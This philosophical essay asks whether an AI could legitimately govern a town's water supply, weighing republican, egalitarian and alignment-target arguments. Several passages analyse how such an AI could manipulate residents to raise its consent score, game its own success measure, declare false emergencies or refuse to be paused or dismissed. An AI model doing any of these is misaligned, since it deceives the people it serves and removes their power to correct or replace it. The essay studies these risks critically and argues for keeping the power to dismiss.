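Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) offers one explanation of what is wrong with being ruled by a superior. Pettit argues that freedom requires non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in your choices, even power they never use badly. On this view, a slave whose master never gives him an order is still unfree, because the master could give one at any moment.

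Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a superintelligent AI that cares about people. He argues that people would be like the pets of a kind owner, free to run about only because the owner allows it. For Sparrow, power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must justify what they do and that people can stop them if the justification fails. An AI that explained its actions but that people could not stop would meet only the first condition. Sparrow thinks that even an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people would dominate them, since it could harm them if it wanted to.

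But almost anyone could be dangerous if their motives changed enough. Your neighbours could overpower you if they all wanted to, yet few people would say that they dominate you. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, thinks it is neither possible nor desirable to eliminate every possibility of domination, and instead ties freedom to the *risk* of wrongful interference. On that view, an infallible and benevolent AI would not threaten freedom. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, questions whether being dominated by a friendly AI would be so bad in any case. Many religious people believe that God has unlimited power over them and do not feel wronged, though they may think God has a claim on them that no machine could have.

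Sparrow is more convincing about what it would be like to live under such an AI. Pettit's informal test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects people to flatter a powerful AI and to worry about how it will react to their plans. People would have no reason to flatter an AI they knew to be infallible, but nobody could be that certain about a real one.

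The power to dismiss the AI would largely answer Pettit's objection, as long as residents could really use it. Their consent alone would not, because people who vote for an AI they can never remove are still dominated, just as a man who signs himself into slavery is still a slave.

### Equal standing and a ruler without rank

Other philosophers object to unelected rule because of how it ranks people. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that people must be able to see that their institutions treat them as equals, and that an equal vote lets them see this. A ruler's promise that it has weighed everyone fairly isn't enough, because everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests.

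An AI could do some of this by publishing how it weighs each resident's needs. But residents also disagree about what equal treatment is. Some may want everyone to get the same number of litres, while others may want large families to get more. If the AI settles that dispute, the residents who lose will not have had an equal say in the decision.

Niko Kolodny argues in *Rule over None II* (2014) that the wrong lies in being subordinate to another person, and that an equal opportunity to influence decisions prevents it. Daniel Viehoff makes a related argument in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), drawing on relationships such as friendship. He argues that friends who disagree about where to go on holiday should not settle it by who has more power over the other, and that democratic procedures let citizens avoid settling their disagreements that way.

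A ruler that isn't a person might escape this objection. People wouldn't have to bow to an AI, and it has no children to favor for the best jobs. A drought also controls people's lives, but nobody feels inferior to the weather. If everyone in town were equally subject to the AI, they might find it easier to treat one another as equals than they would under a council run by a few rich families.

Rule by AI escapes the objection about rank only if nobody controls the AI. Lazar (2024) argues in *Automatic Authorities* that when people effectively control an automated system, they have power over those it affects. Owners or engineers who controlled the AI would therefore outrank everyone else, even if they never gave the residents an order. If nobody controls the AI, Lazar thinks the AI itself probably has the power. The residents would then be equals, but none of them would govern, and Pettit's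 objection is strongest in this case.

The comparison with the weather also has limits. A drought does not give orders or claim that people ought to obey it.

### Which objections survive

| Objection | Infallible | + explainable | + dismissible | + consented to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's faculties decline (Mill) | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| A people achieves less together (Donahue) | Stands | Stands | Weaker | Weaker |
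| Nobody is fit to be a guardian (Dahl) | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Knowing best does not make you boss (Estlund) | Stands | Weaker | Weaker | Falls |
| Unchecked power dominates people (Pettit) | Stands | Stands | Falls | Falls |
| Rule by others denies equal standing (Christiano, Kolodny, Viehoff) | Stands if people control the AI | Weaker | Falls | Falls |

*"Falls" means that the objection counts no more against the AI than against an elected council. Each version keeps the advantages of those to its left.*

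Even perfect results defeat only Mill's and Dahl's objections, which were about the quality of rule. The power to dismiss the AI defeats two objections that better results could not. In the last column, the AI is much like an exceptionally good elected official, and most of its right to rule comes from the residents. Donahue's objection still applies but is weaker, because choosing a good ruler and monitoring it is an achievement of a kind.

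The last column also assumes more consent than any town could get, since somebody always disagrees. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that automated systems often fail a test of consent because people don't understand them and have no real choice about using them. A resident with no other source of water can hardly refuse the AI that supplies it. Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. Dissenters would then have the same complaint they have against any government they voted against.

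Even if an AI could predict the result of a vote, people would still need to vote. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, discuss *Franchise*, an Isaac Asimov story in which a computer interviews one voter and then decides who should run the country. They argue that a people has no pre-existing collective will to measure, because what it wants depends partly on the procedure for finding out. AI summaries of public opinion can therefore help people make up their minds, but should not bind them. A friend who knows you would lend her your car should still ask, because even a perfect prediction of your answer is not consent.

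Arneson would not accept most of this table, since he thinks only results can give anyone a right to power. The disagreement is easier to judge if we separate being justified in doing something from having a right to do it. A hiker who breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard does nothing wrong, but she doesn't own the cabin and has to leave when the storm passes. Lazar similarly accepts that unaccountable power may be justified in a rare emergency, when it is the only way to achieve something important enough. The objections to it still hold in that case, but they are outweighed. Preventing mass deaths could justify imposing an AI on the drought town for a while, but it would not give the AI a right to stay in power after the emergency.

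### When nobody can keep up with the ruler

All of this assumes that residents could understand the AI well enough to judge its explanations and decide whether to dismiss it. If its abilities far exceeded theirs, they might not be able to do either.

Raz thought that people must be able to know that an authority meets his conditions, because otherwise they would obey a legitimate authority only by luck. Placani doubts that they can know this. She argues that evidence that obeying leads to better decisions gives people a reason to act as if the authority were legitimate, but doesn't show that it is. Raz could reply that leading to better decisions, on matters that are right to leave to an authority, is what makes it legitimate. Her point about vagueness is harder to answer. If nobody can say whether it was right to save the laundry's jobs when that meant losing two orchards, nobody can say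 whether the AI chose better than the council would have.

Rost argues that theories of good government have always tacitly assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. If the AI's abilities are far greater than people's, they can no longer judge its record independently. It may change the town so much that nobody else can tell what would have happened without it. It can also predict how people will judge it and adjust its behavior to suit. If residents judge it by whether the taps run, it could keep them running by draining an aquifer that their grandchildren will need. A benevolent AI wouldn't do this, but residents couldn't tell it apart from one that would.

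Following an AI's reasons could be just as hard. Rost distinguishes *opacity*, when people lack the tools to see how an AI reasons, from *incomprehensibility*, when they can see the reasoning but no human mind could follow it. Better tools might fix opacity, but incomprehensibility is harder to fix, because an AI whose advantage comes from reasoning that humans cannot do would lose that advantage if it were limited to reasoning they could follow.

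People might not mind decisions that can't be explained to them if the results were good enough. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) considers the objection that a patient would prefer a mysterious treatment that works better to one her doctors can explain, and replies that this preference depends on particular features of the case. Some are easy to identify: the patient can refuse the treatment, it mostly affects only her, and doctors have tested it on people whose recovery they could observe. In contrast, a grower whose water is rationed can't refuse his ration, and more water for him means less for someone else.

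An AI could also change its rules too quickly for people to follow. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that rules AI agents adapt in real time would lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and would amount to arbitrary power. That seems too strong if the AI publishes a stable formula, such as a fixed share of the reservoir for each person, and only updates the amounts. But if the formula itself changed every hour, residents couldn't plan ahead or tell when the AI had broken its own rules.

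The power to dismiss the AI might also offer little protection. The online essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that even a superintelligence with good aims could defeat any opposition and would find it easy to manipulate public opinion. If so, the residents could remove the AI only if it let them. They would again be relying on its goodwill, which the power to dismiss it was meant to make unnecessary.

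Rost tested a fairly modest version of AI rule against six requirements. The imagined superintelligence is responsible for a limited area, at least tries to do its job, and needs regular renewal by human institutions, which can also override it.

| Requirement | What it means | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the ruler's reasons | Structural failure, needs new theory |
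| Non-domination | Citizens can contest and check its power | Structural failure, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Power stays at the lowest level that can use it well | Structural failure, better design may help |
| Resilience | One breakdown does not bring down everything else | Structural failure, better design may help |
| Accountability | Overseers can demand answers and impose penalties | Depends on technical progress |
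| Corrigibility | People can correct the system or shut it down | Depends on technical progress, and disputed |

*Adapted from Rost.*

A structural failure is one that better engineering of the AI would not remove. In the drought town, for example, an AI that managed the water supply well would tend to acquire other powers. The council might ask it to run the sewers too. In a flood, it might act beyond its powers and earn everyone's gratitude. Because water use depends on what people plant, it might start deciding what growers can grow. Each step could seem sensible, and the town might have voted for some of them.

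Rost also argues that several safeguards would fail together with a superintelligent AI, because they all depend on somebody being able to judge what the AI has done. A central bank, by contrast, may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governors and replace them.

Part of this conclusion is true by definition. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once it is large enough to undermine the checks that work on existing institutions, so those checks fail whenever the gap is radical. The analysis does not show how large such a gap would be, or that any particular AI would create one. People can also often check work they could not do themselves, as when a resident who could never design a dam can see whether it leaks.

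Rost therefore suggests limiting such an AI to areas where people can judge its results, and having several AIs check one another. The first suggestion would work better for leak repairs than for decisions about the town's future. The second would help only if residents could tell whether the AIs agreed because they were right or because they shared a flaw.

A very large gap in ability therefore puts an AI closer to the first column of the earlier table. People could not follow its explanations, dismiss it against its will or give informed consent to its rule, and they would have to take its infallibility on trust. Dahl's objection then applies in a new form, because a perfect guardian is of little use to people who cannot recognise one.

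### Whether anyone should build such a ruler

Lazar thinks we should not build an AI ruler at all. He asks what power is for, how the ruler uses it and who has it. Making an AI beneficial answers only the first question. For example, Facebook's Oversight Board reviews the company's rulings on users' posts, and Lazar thinks its decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures seem impeccable. But the company created the board by its own decision, so he argues that the board has no authority to govern users. In his view, that authority has to come from the people being governed, through democratic procedures.

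He considers it extremely unlikely that an AI ruler could ever have such authority. He therefore thinks researchers should aim to prevent the deployment of all-powerful AI systems rather than to align them with human interests. He would change his mind only if someone solved the problems of legitimacy and authority, which he thinks may be unsolvable.

This conclusion is too broad if it covers an AI that a community has authorised and can remove, because Lazar's own account seems to allow such an AI some authority. He doubts that a people can govern itself by handing over self-government. That doubt is plausible if they hand over everything, but much less so if they write the rules for sharing water and let an AI operate the valves. Lazar also thinks some governing by algorithm is morally necessary, for instance to protect users of online platforms from one another. His argument is strongest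 against an AI that chooses a society's goals.

He also compares handing power to AI with handing it to a "benevolent but capricious" dictator. Caprice is a fair worry about systems whose behaviour nobody can predict, but not about a reliable AI. Even if an AI would have no right to rule, building one could be justified if it were the only way to save a great many lives. The people who would die without it have not consented to dying either. The danger is that the emergency might never end, because an AI that had prevented one drought could always use the risk of another as a reason to stay in power.

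Lazar and Pascal (2024) add support for Lazar's conclusion in *AGI and Democracy*. They expect that if AI becomes better at governing, people will let it make and enforce rules, then choose which problems to work on, and eventually set society's priorities. They think this would happen absent-mindedly rather than through a takeover. They also argue, from decades of experience with automation, that people who are supposed to supervise a machine and step in at critical moments fail to do so. If they are right, a town that installs an AI it can dismiss is likely to lose that ability without anyone choosing to give it up.

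The experience they cite comes from fields such as manufacturing and algorithmic trading. Voters may be more alert than someone watching a control panel, and they do remove governments that are better informed than they are. But voters usually have a rival party ready to take over, while the drought town would have only a council that was forgetting how to run the waterworks.

The town could guard against this by having the council run the water supply for one month a year. Officials would keep their skills, and residents could compare the council's work with the AI's and confirm that they could still dismiss the AI. The town would lose some water each year, and the AI could tell residents exactly how much.

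## What an AI would have to aim at besides welfare

If the council runs the waterworks for one month a year, the residents lose some water but stay able to govern themselves. An AI that aimed only at welfare would have no reason to support this arrangement unless it made the residents' lives go better. Designers who want an AI to preserve people's ability to govern themselves must therefore include something besides welfare in its *alignment target*, which is what they intend the system to aim at or respect.

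### When a worse plan gives better results

Suppose the AI's rationing plan is worth 100 points of welfare if everyone follows it, and the residents' own plan is worth 92. Compliance is 70% if the AI imposes its plan and 85% if the residents choose the plan themselves. All the figures for the town are imaginary.

| | AI's plan, imposed | Residents' own plan | AI's plan, chosen by residents |
|---|---|---|---|
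| Value if everyone complies | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| Compliance | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Value in practice | 70 | 78.2 | 85 |
| Value with perfect enforcement | 100 | 92 | 100 |

*Invented figures, assuming that a plan's value falls in proportion to compliance.*

If the AI has to choose between imposing its plan and letting the residents follow theirs, it should choose theirs, because a slightly worse plan that people follow does more good than a better one they evade. The AI can reach this conclusion just by predicting how people will behave, even if it has no respect for self-government.

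The residents' plan does better only if compliance with it is above 76%, which is about 9% higher in relative terms than compliance with the imposed plan (100 ÷ 92 ≈ 1.09). Many experiments have found no increase in cooperation when people vote on a rule, so in a real town the imposed plan might do better.

Better enforcement would also reverse the ranking of the plans. If the AI put a meter and a remote-controlled valve on every pipe, residents would have to comply with whichever plan was in force, and the AI's plan would be worth 8 points more.

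Some of the remaining reasons to let residents choose are about welfare. For instance, residents may enjoy deciding, or get worse at it if they stop. If the figures of 100 and 92 already include all such effects, the only reason left is that the residents are entitled to run their own town even if this leaves them slightly worse off. That reason is non-instrumental, so an AI that aims only at welfare gives it no weight.

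An AI that cares only about welfare also has no reason to prefer honest evidence to manipulation. While enforcement is imperfect, it gets the best result when the residents choose its plan, so it has a reason to win them over. The last column of the table shows that it scores the same 85 points with either method.

### Three ways to count self-government

Designers could give self-government a weight in the AI's objective, treat it as a constraint, or count it as one of the things people want. If enforcement were now perfect, the AI's plan would score 100 to the alternative's 92.

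If self-government is given a weight, the AI adds a bonus to the score of whichever plan the residents choose. A 10-point bonus raises their plan from 92 to 102, and the AI lets them carry it out. But if the AI improves its own plan to 115, it imposes that plan. A fixed bonus therefore protects self-government only until the AI's plan beats the residents' by more than the bonus. Designers could choose a larger bonus, but nobody knows the right size, and surveys that tried to put a price on free elections gave very different answers depending on the method.

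Giving self-government a weight also allows the AI to trade one group's self-government for another's. An AI that adds up self-government would override one town's vote if doing so kept two other towns free to vote. Nozick described a similar problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He used the term "utilitarianism of rights" for the view that we should only minimise the total violation of rights, and argued that rights instead limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal.

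Under a constraint, the AI may pursue welfare only through plans that a majority of residents has approved, however much better its own plan is. This prevents a large welfare gain from outweighing the residents' choice, but it also binds the AI when they have misread the reservoir and their plan is worth 20 points because the hospital will run dry. Designers could add an exception for disasters, but someone would then have to decide what counts as one. If the AI decides, the residents govern themselves only when it sees no emergency.

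The third approach is to define welfare as satisfied preferences, which already include the residents' wish to decide. If they value deciding at 10 points, their plan again wins by 102 to 100. The residents set this weight themselves, and voting isn't forced on people who would rather not vote. But this approach protects the residents' power to decide only as long as they want it. If their children grow up under the AI and value deciding at only 2 points, their plan scores 94, and the AI takes over. Counting every preference also gives weight to the growers' wish to control other people's water.

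### When the AI can change what it is measuring

A persuasive AI can defeat all three approaches more easily. Suppose designers give each plan up to 20 points for consent, in proportion to the share of residents who approve of it. At first 90% approve of the residents' plan and 30% approve of the AI's, so the total scores are 110 and 106, and the residents keep their plan.

The AI then talks to everyone who objects to its plan. If it wins over 48% of them, as AI did in the persuasion experiments, the plan's approval will rise to about 64% and its score to about 113. The AI could then impose the plan and truthfully report that most residents approve.

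With perfect enforcement and no points for consent, the AI would have gained nothing by changing anyone's mind. The designers added the points to protect the residents, but this gave the AI a reason to try to change their minds.

A constraint has the same weakness. If the AI needs a majority, it only has to win over about three in ten of its opponents, or offer them a choice between its plan and a hopeless alternative. If it counts residents' preferences, it can persuade the residents that deciding isn't worth much trouble.

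*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through their dealings with AI. The fact that an AI satisfies the preferences people express therefore doesn't show whether it respected their agency or shaped what they want.

One response is to use the preferences residents had before the AI arrived. That removes the reward for manipulating their preferences, but ignores what residents have learned since. A resident who discovers that her well is contaminated should be able to change her mind and have the change count. *Constructive Alignment* adds that people have preferences at several levels and over different periods. The same resident may want a long shower tonight, want to become less wasteful, and want the orchards to outlive her. A record of what she wanted on one day does not show which of these should prevail.

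A better target would be consent that passes a test like Bernard Williams's, given by residents who had heard rival advice and knew how the AI had tried to influence them. Someone other than the AI would have to apply the test.

### What people would want if they knew more

One of the oldest proposals, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), avoids relying on what people currently say they want. Yudkowsky worries about well-meant targets that leave things out, and mentions *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story in which robots protect people from harm and distress but care nothing for their liberty.

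Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instruction, but he wants the diamond and would have asked for box B if he had known where it was. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everyone. The AI works out what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together, and acts where those wishes agree.

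He describes three things that should make the AI cautious. *Spread* is how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wish is, *muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. The AI should need more agreement to steer people towards one particular future than to prevent a narrow range of bad ones. Agreement also depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of people might block a weak, muddled wish of 60%.

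Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point for a superintelligence serving all of humanity, and it could later be replaced by something better. In the drought town, it would have the AI aim at self-government as well as welfare wherever the residents would still want to govern themselves after learning the facts. If they prefer their own plan only because they think a contaminated well is clean, their vote is like Fred's request for box A. If they would still prefer to run their own water supply after learning the facts, the AI should let them, even if the result is 8 points worse. If they would still be divided over the orchards, it should keep the options open, perhaps by giving enough of the trees the minimum water they need to survive.

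An AI that aims at what people would think if they knew more has less to gain from persuasion, because a manipulated opinion doesn't meet that target. The danger is that nobody else can check the AI's estimate of what people would think, so it could tell a resident who voted against its plan that a wiser version of her approves.

Yudkowsky recognises this danger between human beings. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are too unreliable at guessing what others would want and too inclined to meddle. He does not apply this rule to a powerful AI. Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred tells it to stop arguing, and it grants the wish, which kills him. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between this and shooting Fred.

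He does include safeguards. The AI shuts down or replaces itself if people's extrapolated wishes reject the arrangement, and control should shift towards direct voting as people become wiser. A "Last Judge" might also inspect the predicted outcome and allow or veto it. But the shutdown depends on extrapolated wishes, so a real vote to dismiss the AI might not trigger it. Even an accurate extrapolation would only predict the residents' consent without their having given it.

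### Standards that people agree on

Other proposals give people's agreement a larger part. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI should meet standards suited to its social role, and that the people with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree on those standards. The paper rejects the common views that an AI serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and that an AI serving many should do the same for their combined preferences.

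An AI with the role of water manager might have to keep the hospital supplied, report the reservoir level truthfully and repair leaks. Deciding whether the orchards or the laundry should get water might fall outside its role, just as an accountant doesn't decide what a client should spend money on. The AI would then have to stay within its role as well as care about welfare. Changing what the residents want wouldn't be part of managing water, even if it would improve their lives.

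Negotiating the standards is the difficult part. If everyone has to agree, the growers can block any standard that puts their trees at risk. If a majority is enough, the growers may lose every vote. An AI that advises the negotiators could also end up with a wider role than they would have given it without its advice.

*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) focuses on what an AI owes to people with competing claims. It argues that two popular targets, doing what users intend and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when an AI affects several parties, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify the AI's actions to all of them. For example, a town's AI can't decide how to divide water just by aiming to be helpful if more for the grower means less for the laundry.

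They would instead align AI with principles that people with different values reach through a fair process. In the drought town, the residents and growers might agree to supply the hospital first, share the remaining water equally, and compensate anyone who loses a livelihood. The grower would still have lost her trees, but she could demand compensation under a principle she had helped to make. A welfare-maximising AI might also pay her, but only if that did more good than spending the money on someone else.

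An AI could try to save time by working out what people would agree to. According to resource-rational contractualism, people approximate the agreement that fair bargaining would produce, using quick rules where a full negotiation would take too much effort. Gabriel and Franklin suggest in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* that a version centred on impartial deliberation could help find principles for AI and guide its moral reasoning efficiently. The town's AI might cut every ration equally in a normal week and simulate a fuller negotiation only when the orchards were at stake. That would be a sensible way to draft a proposal, which the real growers could then accept or reject.

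### Keeping people powerful

An AI could also aim to increase what people are able to do, without judging what they should want. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a target of this kind. In a simplified version, a person's power *X* depends on *v*, the probability that she could achieve each goal she might have:

*X* = *v*₁² + *v*₂² + *v*₃² + …

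Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more. One goal she is sure to achieve adds 1, while two goals she has a 50% chance of achieving add only 0.25 each. The AI then combines everyone's power into a score:

Score = −(1/*X*₁ + 1/*X*₂ + 1/*X*₃ + …)

This favours equality. Two people with a power of 2 each give a score of −1, while a power of 3 for one and 1 for the other gives −1.33, although the total power is the same. The full version lets designers adjust both preferences and accounts for the future and people's limited rationality. The AI also maximises only "softly", favouring high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one.

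Suppose every resident of the drought town has three private goals, such as washing, gardening and running a business. Each goal has a 90% chance of success if the AI imposes its plan and an 80% chance under the council. Each resident might also want to change how the town shares its water, which is impossible under the imposed plan and has a 50% chance under the council. A resident's power, the sum of the squared probabilities, is then 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 under the AI and 3 × 0.64 + 0.25 = 2.17 under the council, so the AI would impose its plan.

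If the designers list three political goals instead of one, her power under the council rises to 2.67, and the AI would leave the council in charge. So how much the AI values self-government depends on how finely the designers divide up people's possible goals. Under either list, though, the best arrangement would be for the AI to work the valves while residents kept their power over the rules, as long as this didn't make their private goals harder to achieve. With one political goal, that arrangement would give each resident a power of 2.68.

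This target has an important advantage over satisfying preferences. It counts goals that people might have, so the AI gains nothing by persuading them to want less. But the AI can still have a reason to deceive them. If exaggerating the drought made everyone save water, the extra reserves could leave them all with more options.

Heitzig and Potham expect the AI to accept correction and to ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. They also acknowledge that it might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused. They are unsure whether this would be bad, since the AI would do it only when it increased people's combined power. But even if refusing a pause increased the residents' combined power, they would still have lost the power to pause the AI. So far the evidence for this behaviour comes from analysing simple situations and an experiment in a small simulated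 world. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people, and warn that an AI with a conveniently inaccurate picture of human behaviour could fall into wishful thinking.

### Keeping the power to dismiss

A narrower target is revocability. An AI that aimed to be revocable would accept dismissal, make sure the council could still replace it, and give outsiders the data they need to judge its work. People could then correct mistakes in any of its other aims, including mistakes the designers never thought of.

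Keeping the council in practice could lower welfare only slightly. If it runs its own plan for one month a year with perfect enforcement, the town's average falls from 100 to about 99.3. Now suppose the AI might have a hidden flaw that makes its plan worthless. If nobody can dismiss the AI, the average stays at zero. If the residents can, they notice the flaw and return to their own plan, which gives an average of 92. The month of practice then raises the expected average if the chance of such a flaw is above about 0.7%.

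That calculation is about welfare, so it gives no reason why people should be able to dismiss an AI that never makes mistakes. The ideal of non-domination does give a reason, because people can be at someone's mercy even when nobody harms them.

Revocability works better as a constraint than as a weighted term in the AI's objective. An AI that adds up points has a reason to avoid dismissal, because it expects the town to lose 8 points without it. A strict rule against resisting dismissal removes that calculation, but the AI must also not make dismissal pointless by letting the council's skills decay or by talking residents out of ever considering it. Even a fully dismissible AI needs something else to aim at, since revocability does not determine how it should divide this week's water.

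### What AI companies have written

Three major AI companies have published rules for their own models that cover more than welfare. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to train its Claude models, and describes it as the final authority on how they should behave. The constitution tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude is meant to consider whether people gained the power by methods widely seen as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check it, and whether they are acting openly.

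These tests mainly concern how people get and use power, so good results alone would not pass them. A mayor who asked Claude to hide the reservoir figures until after an election would fail all three, even if her water policy was excellent. Anthropic also urges extreme caution about giving AI high-stakes power that people might be unable to take back, which counts against the arrangement where nobody can dismiss the town's AI.

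Anthropic acknowledges that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Facebook's Oversight Board argues in *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that Anthropic promises Claude will mean well, but gives users no protection and no way to object if it doesn't. An article in Lawfare argues that calling the document a constitution overstates its legitimacy and obscures where the power to shape the AI lies.

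OpenAI commits in its *Model Spec* (2025) to keeping humanity in control of how people use AI and how its behaviour is shaped. It also promises not to let its models be used to manipulate people, undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. The promise about civic participation is unusual because it covers harm that people might not notice. An AI that made a town's meetings so unnecessary that nobody came could erode participation without deceiving anyone. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI adds that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

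Under the same framework, a model gives priority to OpenAI's instructions, then to those of the developer who builds a product with it, then to the user's. If the town's council built its water system on such a model, OpenAI would outrank the council, which would outrank the residents. Users can change many default behaviours, but only within limits set by OpenAI and the developer. This order may be sensible for a commercial assistant, where the company has to prevent misuse, but it is wrong for a government because it puts the people being governed last.

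Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models makes human control the overriding objective, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Under the code, models must not try to evade human oversight, and should fail at a task rather than break the rules to complete it. Microsoft published the draft in September 2026 and was not yet using it in training. It planned to consult the public, revise the code by the end of the year and use it to guide models from 2027. Microsoft AI's earlier essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, favoured advanced systems that work on particular problems within limits over unbounded systems with a lot of autonomy.

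In the drought town, an AI following such a code would leave a valve shut if the people in charge had locked it, even if opening it would save the orchards. This prevents the AI from seizing power, but an occupying army or a corrupt mayor could keep complete control of the AI and use it to rule everyone else. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* rejects a future in which a few people control AI or receive most of its benefits. But a company that writes, interprets and can rewrite its own rules is still among the few who control AI.

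### Letting the public write the rules

In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2024) proposes that the public, instead of companies, write the principles used to train AI models. He builds on Anthropic's training method, in which a model receives feedback on how well its answers fit a set of written principles. The public would write the principles through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would then have to use them to train every leading AI model operating in the country, including both private and government systems.

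Abiri thinks AI authorities lack legitimacy for two reasons. People cannot see how the systems reach their decisions, which he calls the *opacity deficit*. The systems are also outside the shared life and arguments of any particular society, which he calls the *political community deficit*. Principles written by a company make the general rules easier to see, but they do little about the political community deficit, because the company still makes political choices for everyone else. Public drafting would address both problems, though it still would not show a resident exactly why the AI cut her ration.

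Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment. It assumes that AI will transform who has power in society and that training on written principles works. A small trial suggests that the drafting is feasible. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles, then trained a model on the result. But the participants were only advising Anthropic, which remained free to ignore them.

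In the drought town, public authorship would let residents decide what the water is for before the AI starts dividing it. They might require a vote before the AI lets the last of the old orchards die, whatever the result of the welfare calculation. That would address the objection of the grower who accepts every forecast but thinks adding up individual welfare misses something. It would not protect her if most residents cared little about the orchards.

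If a whole country writes one set of principles, distant voters may also decide how the town's AI should treat orchards. Residents who write the rules once could still lose control of them later. Their children would need to be able to change the rules and to have someone other than the AI judge whether it was following them. Abiri's proposal includes AI courts as well as the drafting process.

### When the AI is right and people die

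All these limits lead to worse outcomes when the AI really does know better. Suppose each of the 8 points between the plans represents one life a year. If the residents keep their own plan, eight people die each year who would have lived under the AI's. Yudkowsky's genie example raises the same objection, since someone who could prevent a death but defers to a mistaken wish seems partly responsible for it.

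The objection is strongest when the people who die did not make the choice. Hospital patients who lose their water because of other people's votes have not consented, and the majority's right to run its own affairs does not obviously include a right to endanger them. Many democracies already protect some rights that an ordinary majority cannot remove. The residents could likewise guarantee drinking water and the hospital's supply, have the AI enforce that minimum, and vote on the rest. If six of the eight deaths came from shortages at the hospital, this would prevent those six while leaving residents in charge of most of the water.

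The town could prepare for emergencies in the same way. Its rules might let the AI take over the valves for two weeks at a time when the reservoir falls below a certain level, and require a vote for any extension. Someone else would have to read the gauge, or the AI could declare an emergency itself by reporting a low level.

Giving the AI a general power to override people whenever it is right would be much riskier, because in practice it would override them whenever it calculated that it was right. Suppose AIs override the residents of 20 towns. In 19 towns this saves eight lives each, but in the last an undetected error kills 200 people. The AIs were right 95% of the time, yet they saved 152 people and killed 200. Letting the towns decide for themselves would have been safer, even though their plans were usually worse.

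If the AI were infallible, this reply would fail and some people would die for the sake of self-government. Societies already accept some deaths to preserve freedom when they allow alcohol, motorcycles and mountain climbing, but those risks fall largely on people who choose them. Water rationing is different because everyone depends on the same reservoir. If the residents' plan would kill thousands, the AI could be justified in overriding them until the danger passed. If it would shorten a few lives slightly, most people would probably think the residents should still decide.

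There is no formula for the cases in between, and the residents can judge them only if they know how many people each plan is expected to kill. The AI should give them its estimates before they vote, and engineers who don't answer to the AI should be able to check those estimates.
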